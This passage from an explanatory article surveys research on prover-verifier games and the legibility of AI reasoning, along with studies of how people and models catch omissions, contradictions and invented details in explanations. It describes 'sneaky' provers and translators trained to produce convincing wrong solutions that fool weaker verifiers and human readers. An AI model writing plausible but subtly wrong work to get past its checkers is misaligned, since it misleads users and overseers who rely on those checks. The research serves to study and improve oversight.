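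The benefit carried over to people. In nearly 16,000 judgments, again with a 45-second limit, participants judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as training progressed. By the end, those solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and the prover solved substantially more problems than the original model.

In a pilot with ten participants, sneaky solutions seemed to become harder for people to catch, but participants saw the rounds in order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the result. In one late example, three rooms with a total area of 1,150 square feet need paint, a gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50, and two people split the bill. The solution's only error is giving 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which leads to four gallons instead of three and $100 per person instead of $75.

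Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had a ten-thousandth, the solutions became nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they also say poorly chosen training settings may be the cause. In this method, unlike in learning by teaching, a less capable reader may be an advantage if it can still check the work.

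Making solutions easier to check lowered accuracy, an effect researchers call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy of the 2024 model at 60%, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct. They proposed dividing the work between a solver, trained for accuracy, and a translator, which rewrites the solver's solution for a small verifier without changing the answer. In their tests, the solver got 57.0% of problems right, the translator's versions 56.9%, and their reproduction of the original game 22.3%. All the models were small, and Kim and Lee didn't test the solutions on people.

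The translator keeps the solver's answer even when it is wrong, as it was on 43% of the problems. During training, the translator lost reward when it made a wrong answer more convincing than its other attempts did. Ideally, this would teach it to make errors easy to see, but Kim and Lee did not measure how often readers found them.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether weaker models are also better at finding errors in reasoning they can use. They scored 12 open reasoning models by how well two small models could finish problems from part of their reasoning. In maths, small models raised fewer false alarms and caught more errors when checking the reasoning of higher-scoring models. In law-school logic questions with planted errors, they raised fewer false alarms but caught no more errors. In graduate-level science,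 the relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for length, probably because the small models didn't know the relevant facts.

The most accurate of the 12 models, GPT-OSS-120B, came second to last for how much its reasoning helped the small models. When one of the small models checked GPT-OSS-120B's maths, the F1 score fell from 0.83 for planted errors to 0.47 for natural ones. The natural errors came from harder problems, which may explain part of the drop. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness, so accuracy and usefulness to a weaker reader don't always conflict. These results are correlations, so they don't show that making reasoning easier to follow would make its errors easier to find.

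### What human readers catch

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied which flaws people detect in a model's explanations of moral judgments about scenes shown in a picture and a short text. Some explanations were flawless, and the researchers altered others to omit an important step, contradict themselves or include an invented detail. Each of 800 people read one explanation, said whether it contained an error, and rated their agreement with the judgment and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

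| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Step omitted | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most readers missed the omissions. If half of a model's explanations omitted an important step and the rest were flawless, then by Bayes' rule an explanation in which a reader found nothing wrong would still have a 42% chance of omitting a step. If the flawed half contained contradictions instead, the chance of a contradiction would be 27%.

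An omission is harder to notice than a contradiction or an invented detail, because the reader has to know what should have been there. Park and colleagues point out that people often leave obvious premises unstated, so a reader may fill the gap without checking whether the missing premise is true. Some readers may also have noticed an omission but not reported it because they considered it a harmless shortcut, in which case the measured detection rate is too low.

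Omissions were also the hardest errors for six AI models to detect. The models caught between 30% and 68% of them, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. A prompt that listed the types of error raised detection of omissions from 31% to 79%, while false alarms stayed at 20%. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to half of the flawless explanations. Omissions were also the most common flaw in the explanations these models normally wrote.

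Confident wording made readers less likely to report errors. They reported errors in 40.5% of explanations with phrases such as "without doubt", 47.0% of those with the original wording, and 50.4% of those with hedges such as "perhaps". These percentages appear to include explanations that had no errors, so some of the difference may come from false alarms. Tone hardly changed agreement or trust.

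The errors were planted, and moral judgments are hard to check, so readers may do better on other tasks. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. They got 48.5% right when they saw only its predictions and 72.5% when they also saw its explanations. The explanations clearly helped, perhaps because readers could compare each step with the text of the question, but when the model was wrong, readers who saw its explanations still answered only 47.5% of the questions correctly.

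Readers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have caught an error. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed a check, and sometimes passed the checks despite containing a defect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident.

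Some of the reviewers had run only generic checks or had never produced evidence that would reveal the defect. Others saw the evidence and misread it. They were reviewing code, but a reader of an explanation can make the same mistake. Someone who has carefully checked four correct steps may feel sure of the answer without having checked the step that contains the error.

### When simplification removes the wrong step

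A simpler explanation can hide an error by leaving out the step that contains it. In a sample problem from Kim and Lee, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the solver had to find the total. It calculated 3 × 42 = 126, added 42 and answered 168. After eight rounds of training, the translator's version gave yesterday's 42 books and today's 126, then stated the answer as 168 without showing the addition.

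The sneaky translator's wrong solution to the same problem also gave 42 and 126, then stated the answer as 126. Both solutions leave out the addition, so they differ only in the final answer. A reader can tell which answer is right only by working out that the problem calls for an addition and doing it.

The same could happen with the function that Gemma misread. An explanation for a beginner might describe randomNum(10, 2) as picking a random whole number between two limits. That sounds clear but omits the final addition of 2, which shows that the result can be as high as 11.

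Simplification is therefore most likely to expose an error when it splits the faulty step into smaller ones, and most likely to hide it when it merges that step into the result. A user could ask for simpler words but still require the model to show every calculation. They could also look for gaps by trying the explanation on new numbers. If the library had lent 50 books yesterday, a student following the translator's short solution would calculate 150 for today and find no step for adding the other 50.
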